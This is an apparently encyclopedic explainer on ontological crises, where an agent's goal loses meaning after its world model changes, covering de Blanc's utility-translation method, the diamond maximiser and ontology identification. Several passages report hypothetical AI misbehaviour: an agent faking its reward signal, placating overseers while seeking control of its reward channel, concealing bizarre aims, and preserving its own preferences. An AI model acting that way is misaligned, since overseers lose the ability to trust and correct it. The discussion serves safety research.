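# Keeping an agent's goals meaningful when its world model changes ontology

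## Goals written in the terms of a world model

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to things in one model of the world, but it has since adopted another model that may not contain them. Later writers cite the statement of the problem in Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), wrote mainly about artificial agents but noted that humans face such crises too.

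An agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. It needs a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict its observations and the results of its actions. A chess program's world model consists of a board, the pieces and the rules. A weather service's consists of a grid of pressures, temperatures and winds, and equations that predict how these change from one hour to the next. A world model's ontology is the kinds of things, properties and relations it includes. *Towards the operationalization of philosophy and wisdom* gives the examples of chemistry, which deals in atoms, molecules and reactions, and economics, which deals in agents and utility functions. A chemist's model of a bakery contains starch and carbon dioxide but no prices, so nobody could use it to tell whether the bakery made money last year.

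The usual way to write down a goal is a utility function: a rule that gives each possible state of the world, as the agent models it, a number saying how good it is. An idealised agent then chooses by arithmetic. For each action *a* it goes through the states *s* that might follow, multiplies the probability of each state by its utility, and adds up the products:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{s} P(s\mid a)\,U(s)$$

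The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over states of each state's probability *P* times its utility *U*. The world model supplies *P* and the goal supplies *U*. The sum is defined only if both use the same set of states, and in an ontological crisis they no longer do.

### Goals about the world and goals about observations

De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by defining utility on the agent's percepts. However much the agent's model of physics changes, its camera still delivers the same kinds of pixels, so the set of possible percept sequences stays fixed. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, works this way. It weighs every computable explanation of its inputs, favours the simple ones, and acts to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel, which stay defined whatever it learns about physics.

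De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Nate Soares (2015) gives the example of an agent that receives a video stream and earns reward only when smiling human faces appear in it. If the agent is capable enough, it will very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. Soares argues that having people hand out the rewards would not help for long, since the agent could placate them while it searched for a way to take over the reward channel.

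The video agent is a thought experiment, though Soares also cites a similar real case. Bird and Layzell (2002) used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit, and the result used the tracks of a motherboard as a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The case is good evidence that the easiest way to get a high score need not be the one the designers had in mind, but it is no evidence about whether an agent would compete with people for control of its reward channel.

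A goal about the outside world has to use terms from some ontology. Goals about observations also depend on an ontology, because they assume a list of possible sensor readings. De Blanc leaves open what should happen when someone replaces the agent's sensors.

### The agent that must hold a temperature

In de Blanc's set-up, a programmer designs an ontology, O₀, and assigns utilities to its states by hand. This is possible only because the programmer can understand O₀, and an ontology the agent learned from experience might not be comprehensible. But an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful, so de Blanc lets the agent upgrade or replace O₀. Suppose the agent comes to believe that another ontology, O₁, models its environment more accurately. Its utility function still takes states of O₀ as input, but all its predictions are now about states of O₁. Its original goal, de Blanc writes,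 "may not be well-defined with respect to its new ontology", and the agent must resolve this before it can plan towards the goal.

The paper's example is an agent taught classical physics that has to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the utility function takes the movements of the atoms in the region and returns a number. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither clearly delimited nor fundamental, and the new ontology may not include them at all. The new model therefore does not contain the atomic movements that the utility function needs as input.

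The agent still predicts well, and may now forecast the reading of a thermometer in the region better than before. Temperature also survives in quantum theory, where physicists define it by how a system's entropy changes with its energy. This agrees with the older definition wherever classical physics is a good approximation. But physicists adopted the second definition because they knew what they wanted from the word "temperature", whereas the agent has only a formula about atoms. De Blanc proposes mapping each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, but describes this method as ad hoc.

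### The diamond maximiser

To separate the difficulty from the vagueness of the goals people care about, researchers at MIRI looked for a goal that leaves little room for vagueness. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the amount of diamond in the environment. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) treats this as its own open problem, which is to specify a program that, run on an unphysically large but finite computer, would create as much diamond as possible.

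Yudkowsky published the problem on Arbital, a reference site, where the *Diamond maximizer* entry defines the goal exactly. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way, measured along each atom's own path through spacetime. Yudkowsky would accept any precise definition, as long as it does not reach its maximum at something people would not call diamond.

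This set-up deliberately avoids the difficulties of conveying complicated human values to the agent and of limited computing power. An agent on a physical computer must still reason about itself as part of the world, and about other agents that can predict what it will do. A simpler version, the unreflective diamond maximiser, removes these difficulties too by running the agent on a computer outside the physics it acts on and leaving out any similar agents. The main difficulty that plausibly remains is ontology identification.

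Soares and Fallenstein frame ontology identification as two technical questions. Given a goal specified in some ontology, and a world model, how can one find the goal's ontology inside the world model? And which types of world model make this possible? These questions arise in an ontological crisis, but they arise just as much when the agent first starts running, if it learned its world model from data and nobody knows which parts of that model represent diamonds.

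Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two sources of trouble. People may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, since something unknown may underlie the quarks that make up a carbon nucleus's six protons. Or they may know exactly what diamond is but not how the agent's model represents it. AIXI is a severe case of the second problem. Each of its hypotheses is a computer program that turns the agent's actions into predictions of its sensory input, and only the program's inputs and outputs have a known meaning. The program may contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the world, but there is no general rule for locating it or knowing its format. In an extreme case, the program might predict well because it simulates a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and works out the predictions. Counting diamonds would then require finding that civilisation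 and decoding its thoughts, which might not include a count of diamonds.

A more everyday example appears in *Ontology identification*, a tutorial on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. A programmer shows the machine graphite and diamond through a webcam and finds "carbon" in its model by watching which parts respond. Then the machine reorganises its model to save computation, and the programmer has to find carbon again. According to the tutorial, changes of this kind are likely long before any agent discovers new physics, which makes the problem less remote than the quantum examples suggest.

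A commenter on the Arbital page argues that the problem is an artefact of the diamond maximiser example. Diamond is so easy to describe that people are tempted to write the description directly into the agent, which the commenter says everybody agrees won't work for the goals that matter. On this view, an agent that learned from its perceptions what a "programmer" is could use the same mechanism to learn what a programmer is under a new physical theory. The commenter adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have the same response independently.

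The objection is strong against goals hard-coded in a fixed ontology, which Arbital also rejects. But it does not show that the relearned concept will pick out the same things as the old one, and an agent that acts on the concept needs it to. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a 2016 University of Tartu thesis, instead treats ontology identification as many problems of unequal difficulty, each of which needs its own methods. One broad category concerns granularity, the level of detail at which a model describes things.

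### Neighbouring problems

An agent can often learn about the world without changing its utility function. If the agent with the thermostat goal finds that its region is two degrees colder than it thought, it updates its probabilities but keeps the same utility function, which already covers colder states. De Blanc distinguishes uncertainty about which state the world is in, within a model, from uncertainty about which model is correct. This distinction is less sharp than it seems because, as de Blanc notes, one could instead specify a single model and assign utilities to only some of its states. The agent would then have to extend the utility function to the rest.

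Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, also prefers a continuum in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). At one end is the question of whether a car in a new colour is still a car, which has one trivial answer. At the other end are extreme changes of ontology, where it may be quite unclear what to do.

A goal can also be wrong from the start. An early draft of the diamond problem, still visible in an edit history on LessWrong, counted carbon atoms bonded to three other carbon atoms, which is the arrangement in graphite. The current text has four. The error would not have caused an ontological crisis, because the agent's utility function would still have assigned a definite number to every arrangement of atoms. The agent would have set about filling the universe with graphite. Better physics would not have exposed the mistake, because it was a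 mismatch between what the designers wanted and what they wrote down.

When an agent deliberately changes its values, it replaces one utility function with another, and both may be well-defined on the same states. Soares and Fallenstein observe that agents by default have incentives to preserve their own preferences. They have these incentives because a future self with different goals would usually do less to achieve the present ones. During an ontological crisis, the same incentive gives the agent no guidance. To work out which new utility function would best serve the old goal, the agent would have to score the outcomes in its new model by the old goal, and it does not yet have a way to do that.

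When someone's worldview changes, they may translate some old goals and choose some new values without being able to tell which is which. The LessWrong wiki gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God, finds that goals based on that faith no longer make sense, and has to reconstruct their preferences. Part of this may be translating old goals, if the believer's care for their neighbours never depended on God, and part may be choosing new values.

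### Ontologies and alignments in computer science

Computer scientists also use "ontology" to mean a formal vocabulary with axioms. The vocabulary names classes of things and relations between them, and the axioms constrain what the names can mean, for instance by stating that every accepted paper is a paper. Different groups write such vocabularies independently, so their users want to know which terms match. One test of this matching, in use since 2007, pairs an ontology of human anatomy, which has 3,304 classes, with an ontology of mouse anatomy, which has 2,744.

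A correspondence is a statement that relates a term of one ontology to a term of another. It may mark the two as equivalent, or one as narrower or broader than the other. Some correspondences need several terms at once. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one vocabulary has a class of accepted papers, and the other can express it only as papers that have a decision of type acceptance. A set of correspondences between two ontologies is an ontology alignment, and a program that proposes one is a matching system. Test organisers score such a program by comparing its proposals with a reference alignment, a set of correspondences that they take as correct.

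Researchers have publicly compared matching systems since 2004, when an information integration conference and a contest at a semantic web workshop each ran a trial. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative now coordinates the comparisons, and its campaigns run up to 2026. The 2025 campaign had 12 tracks and 20 participants.

"Alignment" has another meaning in AI safety, where Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system aligned when it reliably pursues beneficial goals. An ontology alignment contains no goals, so even a flawless one would be as useful to a harmful agent as to a helpful one.

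The two senses of "ontology" are more similar, since in both the ontology determines what anyone can refer to. But an anatomy vocabulary doesn't predict anything, and its classes have readable labels that a matching system can compare. A world model learned from data may have no labels.

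## When a change of world model leaves a goal undefined

An agent can replace its whole world model and still have a usable goal. The goal becomes undefined only if four premises are all true:

1. The goal assigns values to states or things in the old ontology.
2. The agent now predicts and plans with a new ontology.
3. The new ontology does not contain the terms that the goal uses.
4. Nothing else settles how the goal applies to the new ontology, such as a definition that links old terms to new ones, or a person whom the agent can ask.

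If all four premises hold, the agent has probabilities for one set of states, utilities for another and no rule for matching them. The argument is valid, but it cannot be used to predict what the agent will do next, and it does not apply to an agent for which even one premise is false.

Rao Pärnpuu's Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, adds two conditions for the problem to arise in practice. The agent must learn well enough to reach a model that its designers could not foresee, and it must have enough autonomy that nobody rewrites the goal by hand when the model changes. In 2016 Pärnpuu did not consider the problem practical, because programmers either kept an agent's representation fixed or stayed in control while it changed.

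### Goals about percepts and reward

AIXI avoids an ontological crisis because its goal concerns only the rewards it receives. It can replace a classical explanation of its inputs with a quantum one without changing its goal, because every explanation it considers predicts rewards.

De Blanc does not dispute that a reward-based goal stays defined, but objects that it is the wrong goal because reward is only a proxy for the changes that builders want. De Blanc would write those changes into the utility function rather than into "an external system that the agent may seek to manipulate".

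The LessWrong tutorial on ontology identification considers a compromise that limits the agent's hypotheses to causal models instead of allowing arbitrary programs. Its example is the dynamic Bayesian network, which models how variables influence one another from one moment to the next. A goal could then refer to "the cause of a picture of a diamond". The picture is a percept, so it stays defined when the agent's model of physics changes, and the causal model connects it to the object outside. But a picture has many causes, including the lamp, the lens and perhaps a printed photograph, so the goal would need some way to choose among them. The tutorial also warns that the network might represent the world only by simulating some other program, which would again make the diamond hard to locate in the model.

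### Agents that never leave their ontology

The problem assumes that an agent can adopt a new ontology, which the textbook theory does not allow. In that theory, an agent starts with a prior, which is a probability for every hypothesis it will ever consider, and a utility function over those same hypotheses. It learns only by moving probability from some hypotheses to others. It cannot adopt a model outside this set of hypotheses, so no observation can make its utility function undefined.

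Such an agent must still handle observations that its hypotheses did not predict. If it has only a few hypotheses, its predictions get worse, and probability shifts to whichever hypothesis fails least badly. If its hypotheses are rich enough to describe computers, it can model the new findings in its old terms.

The LessWrong tutorial illustrates the second case with an imaginary agent, AIXI-atomic. All its hypotheses are simulations of classical physics as understood around 1900, and its utility function counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. In the real universe, it would eventually observe nuclear and quantum effects. The simplest explanation available to it would then be an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The amount of diamond would still be well defined, but it would now be the amount in the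 imagined universe containing the computer. The agent would act to increase that amount, and the tutorial does not guess what its actions would look like from outside.

The tutorial adds that a prior which rules out universes made of quarks produces the same behaviour as a utility function that is indifferent to them. To see why, let *Q* be the set of histories in which quarks exist, and let the utility function give every one of them the same value *c*. Then

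$$EU(a)=P(Q)\,c+\sum_{s\notin Q}P(s\mid a)\,U(s)$$

No action changes whether the universe consists of quarks, so the first term is the same for every action and cannot affect the choice. An agent that gives *Q* zero probability drops the first term and multiplies the second by a positive constant, so it ranks actions the same way. For practical purposes, AIXI-atomic is indifferent to everything that happens in our universe.

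The objection is therefore correct, and an agent with a fixed prior has no ontological crisis. The drawback depends on the prior. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable explanation, so the truth is probably among them, but nobody can define a goal about diamonds in terms of programs they can't read. AIXI-atomic's hypotheses are easy to read, but all of them are false. The hope in the tutorial is for a language of causal models between these two, general enough to describe any computable world but orderly enough that "diamond" would appear in a list of categories. De Blanc suggests that programmers could specify a utility function on one ontology and have it translated automatically to a family of others before they switch the agent on. That agent would also avoid a crisis while running, but only because the programmers had already solved the translation problem.

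One could also try to freeze an ontology that the agent has learned. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the representations that advanced AI might form, calls this locking and raises the worry that it would limit what the agent can learn, since some discoveries can't be stated without new concepts. Locking only the goal's vocabulary would let the agent's predictions keep improving, but the agent would then need a map from its new predictions back to the old vocabulary, and the lack of such a map was the original problem.

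Even with such a map, a goal in old terms may rank the agent's new options poorly. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants by the ants' own concepts. In one scenario, the humans may study disease freely but may take only actions that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In another, the ant hill is a sacred concept, so the humans guard the Earth from meteorites but can never settle ants on other planets, because that would mean altering the hill. Conitzer is writing about how to instruct superintelligent AI, and nobody's ontology breaks down in these scenarios, but they show how much an agent may have to forgo if its goal keeps to concepts it has outgrown.

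### Kinds of change, roughly in order of difficulty

Most new beliefs don't change an agent's ontology. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes an ontic shift, such as coming to believe that a dog called Fido exists, from an ontological shift, such as concluding that there are no dogs or that dogs are a different kind of thing than one had thought. Only an ontological shift can remove the terms in which a goal is defined, and the amount of damage this does varies considerably.

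A change of world model is usually easiest to deal with when it adds finer detail. For example, an agent that models the world as atoms might learn that atoms consist of nuclei and electrons. It then needs what philosophers of science call bridge laws, statements that something falls under an old term exactly when it falls under a certain new one. One such law is that a carbon atom is an atom whose nucleus has six protons. With enough bridge laws, each detailed state determines what is true in the old terms, so the agent can keep using its old utility function. Pärnpuu gives the molecular theory of heat as a case where this works.

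Bridge laws become harder to write when many different physical arrangements can produce the same property. Humans and chimpanzees may both feel pain through different brain processes, and more than one combination of genes produces blue eyes. The bridge law then has to list all the arrangements, and the agent may not know that its list is incomplete. Pärnpuu points out that an agent that knew of only one genetic combination for blue eyes would not realise it had a problem. The agent could discover the omission by looking at people's eyes, but there is no equally simple check for pain.

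A coarser model can leave out information that the agent's goal depends on. According to the LessWrong tutorial, a realistic agent would model an aeroplane as having wings, without tracking every atom in them. If the agent's goal is about carbon atoms, it can't work out how many there are from the shape of a wing alone. It could estimate the number, or go back to the detailed model whenever it evaluates a plan, provided it has kept that model and can tell when it needs it. When the tutorial appeared, nobody had proposed a formal way to do probability theory on maps with several levels of detail, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

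When one term splits into several, further information may not settle which of them the goal covers. Suppose an agent that counts carbon atoms discovers neutrons and finds that some carbon nuclei have six and others eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as carbon-12 but is heavier. The old goal never distinguished the two, so it doesn't determine whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond allows any number of neutrons, but a designer in 1900 could not have written that clause. The tutorial compares the choice to deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person. It calls the choice value-laden because someone could know every fact about the chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the animal.

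A new theory can also regroup things across the old boundaries. In Newton's physics, all observers agree on which events happen at the same moment, but in relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about distant events. The goal of having as many happy people as possible at every moment then has a different reading for each observer's way of dividing events into moments. Pärnpuu follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend in holding that the concepts of Newton's and Einstein's theories are logically unrelated, though both theories describe the motion of the planets well. Pärnpuu ranks such cases as the hardest because bridge laws and more observations are not enough, and the agent has to understand the theories themselves. This is too pessimistic for many goals. The two theories make almost identical predictions at everyday speeds, so a goal about people on Earth would barely change, and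 an agent would have to choose a reading only if its plans involved very fast spacecraft.

If a term in the agent's goal has no counterpart in the new ontology, the goal no longer refers to anything. For example, a medieval designer might have told a machine to eliminate witches, and the machine might later adopt a world model that doesn't include them.

Pärnpuu also describes changes of context, in which the model covers more of the world at the same level of detail. For example, an agent that drives people to work to raise economic growth might learn astrophysics and find that one car journey makes almost no difference to the universe. Pärnpuu worries that the agent would lose interest in driving. An expected-utility maximiser would not, because it compares actions with each other, not with the size of the universe. It would stop driving only if it found a better action using the wider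 model, and it would then still be pursuing its goal as written.

People go through many of these changes without much trouble. A physics student who takes a course on quantum mechanics rarely changes friends or tastes as a result. The student has added an ontology while keeping the old one, so the premise that the old terms are missing is false. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* expects something similar of advanced AI's concepts about everyday things. Once a system can reliably recognize dogs, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use. The essay expects theoretical concepts to keep changing. It notes that physics has replaced most of its basic concepts since the ancient Greeks, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. This is a conjecture from human history, but it suggests that a goal about dogs is safer than a goal about atoms.

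### What an agent might do with a damaged goal

In 2011 Stuart Armstrong published an informal typology of ontological crises, which Pärnpuu reproduces. It sorts them by the state in which they leave the agent:

| Result of the crisis | Armstrong's note | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The world becomes incomprehensible to the AI | Very unlikely | None |
| Utility completely scrambled, and the AI cannot influence it | Uncertain how likely | Low |
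| Utility scrambled, but the AI can influence it | People may be able to detect the change | Very high |
| A lot of noise added to the utility function | Hard to detect | Maximal |
| Some noise added | Small chance of a tolerable result; some precautions may still work | High |

The first outcome is unlikely because the agent worked out the new model itself, presumably to make better predictions. Surprisingly, Armstrong rates a noisy goal as more dangerous than a scrambled one, on the grounds that people would notice an agent with bizarre aims sooner than one whose aims were nearly right. That holds for an agent that acts openly, but a capable agent with bizarre aims would have as much reason to keep its overseers content as one with slightly wrong aims, and might be just as hard to catch. The low rating for an agent that cannot influence its utility is also doubtful, since the agent might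 gather resources on the small chance that it has some influence after all. Armstrong's ratings are informal judgements, and no experiment supports them.

### Asking people, and other ways to restore the goal

An agent unsure how to reinterpret its goal could ask its programmers. The LessWrong tutorial objects that "programmer" is also a term in the agent's ontology. If the agent's definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, the agent may not know whom to ask. A fixed input line would avoid this, because it is a percept and survives the change, but the agent might then try to control what arrives on it.

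*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses that temptation through corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. It considers agents whose goals are part of the state of the world and can therefore change. It calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions are the same whether updates sent through designated channels take effect or the old goal persists. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by blocking an update. This would let people restate the goal after a change of ontology, which makes the fourth premise false. But the definition compares actions by their value under the current goal, so it assumes that the current goal still assigns values. An agent in the middle of a crisis might not meet that condition, so people would do better to send the update before the old terms disappear.

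Pärnpuu suggests that the agent could instead run simulations with its old and new models and keep whichever model lets it achieve the goal better. Pärnpuu also notes a weakness in this test. If the change has corrupted the measure of success, the measure may keep producing numbers with no sign that they have become meaningless.

### Language models and other present systems

Few present AI systems contain an explicit utility function. A language model receives instructions in ordinary language and has dispositions from training, such as a tendency to help or to refuse dangerous requests. People disagree about whether these amount to goals. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that they do not, and that a language model therefore has no goals that could diverge from human values. It treats alignment as a matter of constraining systems within human institutions. Yet the paper accepts that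 reward hacking and fragile behaviour in new conditions are real, just as metal fatigue is real in an aircraft, which has no goals. A version of the problem therefore remains, because if a model's behaviour depends on how it represents a situation, a new representation can change that behaviour, whether or not anyone calls the disposition a goal.

Inferring a utility function from behaviour does not settle the dispute, because a fitted utility function is poor evidence that a system stores a goal in the terms of its ontology, as the first premise requires. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cites theorems, the best known by Leonard Savage, which show that any agent whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some world model. The paper also notes that one may be able to fit a utility function and a world model to an agent that acts purely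 at random, and nobody would conclude that such an agent had learned either.

Some current agents meet that requirement literally. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) describes an agent that builds a world model in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The model declares predicates and actions, and the agent revises it as it explores. To set itself a task, the agent gives a language model its current world model and a "strategic intent" in words. The prompt requires the goal to be a logical formula over predicates that the world model already declares. If a later revision removed one of those predicates, the old formula would be undefined, as de Blanc described. But the agent can prompt the language model for a new formula in the current vocabulary, which leaves the translation to the language model. The prompt includes no instruction to check that the new formula picks out the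 same situations as an earlier one.

In present systems, the problem probably appears mostly as misinterpretation. A language model can nearly always produce some reading of an instruction, so the goal stays defined, but the reading may be wrong. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) says that arguments from before about 2022 need a fresh look, because people can now convey to a computer what their words mean and ten years ago nobody could. The point is reasonable for the diamond maximiser, since a programmer today could ask a model which parts of a scene are diamond instead of searching its internals for a data structure. But interpreting "diamond" as people do today does not settle whether carbon-14 should count, or any other case that people have not yet decided.

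Much then depends on whether more capable models keep the concepts of earlier ones. Developers can pass on a disposition by example. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes training a strong model directly on labels from a weaker one, which does not require the two to share any internal terms. The strong model must then extrapolate to cases the labels don't cover. In a 2026 *Dialogue*, the researcher known as Davidad argues that goodness is a natural abstraction, meaning a concept that very different minds would all arrive at. Davidad thinks that somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it means to be good. If so, greater capability would make the goal more stable.

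*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more doubtful, because "helpful" and "harmless" are human-centred concepts and a character built on them might not keep a superintelligence safe. It does accept that training on examples of helpfulness gives today's models a character that stays helpful in many contexts. Small amounts of training can evoke a whole familiar character. For example, a model trained further on archaic bird names begins to answer questions in Victorian prose. Conitzer likewise accepts that people have a decent idea of what success looks like for today's systems, but expects trouble with options that no human could have thought of. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expects the trouble to begin with concepts that concern the thinker more than the world. The commenter argues that an AI might well have a recognisable concept of an electron but no concept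 of "easy to understand", since a system that never experiences effort has no use for one.

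## Translating a utility function between two state models

When an agent's new world model lacks the terms its utility function was defined in, and the agent has nobody to ask, it needs a rule for translating that function into the new model. De Blanc works out such a rule for a simple kind of world model and tries it on one example.

### Finite state models and the map between them

A finite state model has a fixed number of states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the model moves to a state that depends, with some randomness, on the action and the previous state. The model then produces a sensor reading that depends only on the current state.

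In each model, every action *x* has a transition matrix $T^x$, in which each column gives the probabilities of the next state from one current state. The output matrix $A$ also has a column for each state, which gives the probabilities of the possible readings in that state. A model with four states, two actions and three readings therefore consists of two 4×4 matrices and one 3×4 matrix. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one. De Blanc assumes that both models have the same actions and readings, which are the only labels they share.

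The programmers wrote the utility function $U_0$ for the old states. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state *j* is then an average of old utilities:

$$U_1(j)=\sum_i \phi_{ij}\,U_0(i)$$

The map runs from new states to old ones because $U_0$ accepts only old states as input. If each of four old states were instead mapped to one of five new states, at least one new state would get no utility, and two old states with different utilities might map to the same new state. Reducts, which logicians use when a vocabulary changes, also run from new to old.

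If φ maps each new state to a single old one, two new states can differ in translated utility only if their old states differed in utility. Suppose an agent wants a room to be as warm as possible, its old model records temperature in whole degrees, and its new one records tenths. If φ rounds down, the agent has no reason to heat the room from 20.1 to 20.9 degrees, because both map to 20. If φ maps a new state to a probability distribution over several old ones, the translation can add distinctions, because the average of their utilities may differ from the utility of every old state.

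### Choosing the map

De Blanc sets three requirements:

1. φ depends only on the structure of the two models, so relabelling the states makes no difference.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they are the same apart from the names of their states, φ is an isomorphism.
3. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ is nearly an isomorphism.

De Blanc expects the two models to be nearly isomorphic in practice because they describe the same reality. That is plausible when an agent has miscounted the cells of a corridor, but less so for classical and quantum physics, which describe states very differently even though they agree on many predictions.

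To find the map most like an isomorphism, de Blanc adds a map $\phi^{-1}$ from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse of φ, and adjusts both maps together. The aim is bisimulation, by which de Blanc means that each model can simulate the other. Translating the current state into old terms with φ, applying the old transition matrix, and translating the result back with $\phi^{-1}$ should give the same prediction of an action's effect as using the new model directly. The same should hold with the models exchanged, and a state and its translation should produce similar readings.

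De Blanc measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a true distribution *p* with an approximation *q*:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero when the two agree, grows as *q* gives less probability to what *p* makes likely, and is infinite if *q* rules out something that *p* allows. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The maps should minimise

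$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The two output terms here follow de Blanc's verbal description. The paper's formula has $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ in place of $A_0\phi$, but that product is undefined because the matrix dimensions don't match.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, a commenter asked why de Blanc chose this measure, since it is not symmetric. De Blanc compares the models in both directions, which removes some of the asymmetry, but gives no argument for choosing this measure over others. A more serious gap is that the quantity the search optimizes does not include the utility function, so the search treats an error about a state that the goal depends on like an error about any other state.

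### Four cells that turn out to be five

De Blanc's agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and if it tries to walk past an end, it stays put. It sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc used hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total mismatch. Such a search can get stuck at a solution that only beats its neighbours, and the program did find several of these. The best map after ten runs was this matrix:

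| φ | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how one new cell maps to the old cells. The two end cells map to the old end cells, and the cells next to them map to the old cells in the same positions. The middle cell, which has no counterpart, is split almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3.

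Simulation through the old model works poorly for that middle cell. In the new model, a step left from cell 3 always leads to cell 2. If we instead translate cell 3 into the old model, move left there and translate back, the agent lands in cell 2 with probability 0.355 and in cell 1 with probability 0.510. De Blanc's observation that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it holds for the ends, but the middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. Some loss is unavoidable because when five cells pass through four, their probabilities of returning to themselves can add up to at most 4. Here they add up to about 3.7.

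The original goal gives old cell 4 a utility of 1 and the others 0, so the new utilities are the bottom row of the matrix, and the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end. This agrees with de Blanc's intuition, but the test is easy because the agent can detect when it is at the right end. A goal about its sensor readings would have carried over too.

A goal about a cell without a distinctive reading is harder. If the agent wants to stand in the second cell from the left, the new utilities are the second row of the same matrix:

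| Goal | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end, translated by φ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second from left, translated by φ | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| One step from the left end | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps from the right end | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show where the 0.503 comes from. In the old corridor, the second cell was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, those are two different cells. The new middle cell behaves like old cell 3 when the agent walks left and like old cell 2 when it walks right, so φ divides it between those two old cells.

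Whether this is acceptable depends on what the designer meant. A designer who was counting from the left would assign the middle cell no utility, while one who had never considered which end mattered might accept a half as a compromise. But the calculation treats an undecided question of meaning as uncertainty about a fact, as though the middle cell had a 50.3% chance of being old cell 2.

The number can also change what the agent does. Cell 2 still has the highest utility, but the agent can stay put only at the ends of the corridor, so the best it can do is keep stepping away from cell 2 and back. With the old model and utilities, stepping to either side was equally good, at an average of 0.5 per step. With the translated utilities, alternating between cells 2 and 3 averages 0.75, while alternating between cells 1 and 2 still averages 0.5, so the agent now prefers cell 3's side even though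 nobody gave it that preference.

### States that behave alike but differ in value

In one example, a sealed box holds either a diamond or a piece of glass. The agent can leave the box alone or swap its contents for the other object, and its sensor readings are the same whichever object is inside. The old utility is 1 for diamond and 0 for glass.

Suppose the new model is an exact copy of the old one. A map that sends diamond to diamond and glass to glass has zero mismatch. So does a map that swaps them, because swapping the two states leaves every transition and output matrix unchanged. Both maps are isomorphisms, so both meet de Blanc's requirements, and which one the search finds would depend on where it starts. If it found the map that swaps them, an agent that was 90% sure it had a diamond would exchange it for glass.

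More computing power or a different measure of mismatch would not help, because both maps fit the models' behaviour equally well. Adding an action might help. If the agent could also put a diamond in the box regardless of what was there before, that action would identify the diamond state in both models, and the exchanged map would no longer fit.

When states are hidden, "behaving alike" needs a careful definition. One option is trace equivalence, which holds between two states if every sequence of actions gives the same probabilities of observations from both. Castro and Panangaden show in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the relation between trace equivalence and bisimulation depends on how much the agent can observe. With the action that inserts a diamond, diamond and glass would still be trace equivalent, but de Blanc's criterion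 could tell them apart by how the agent reaches them.

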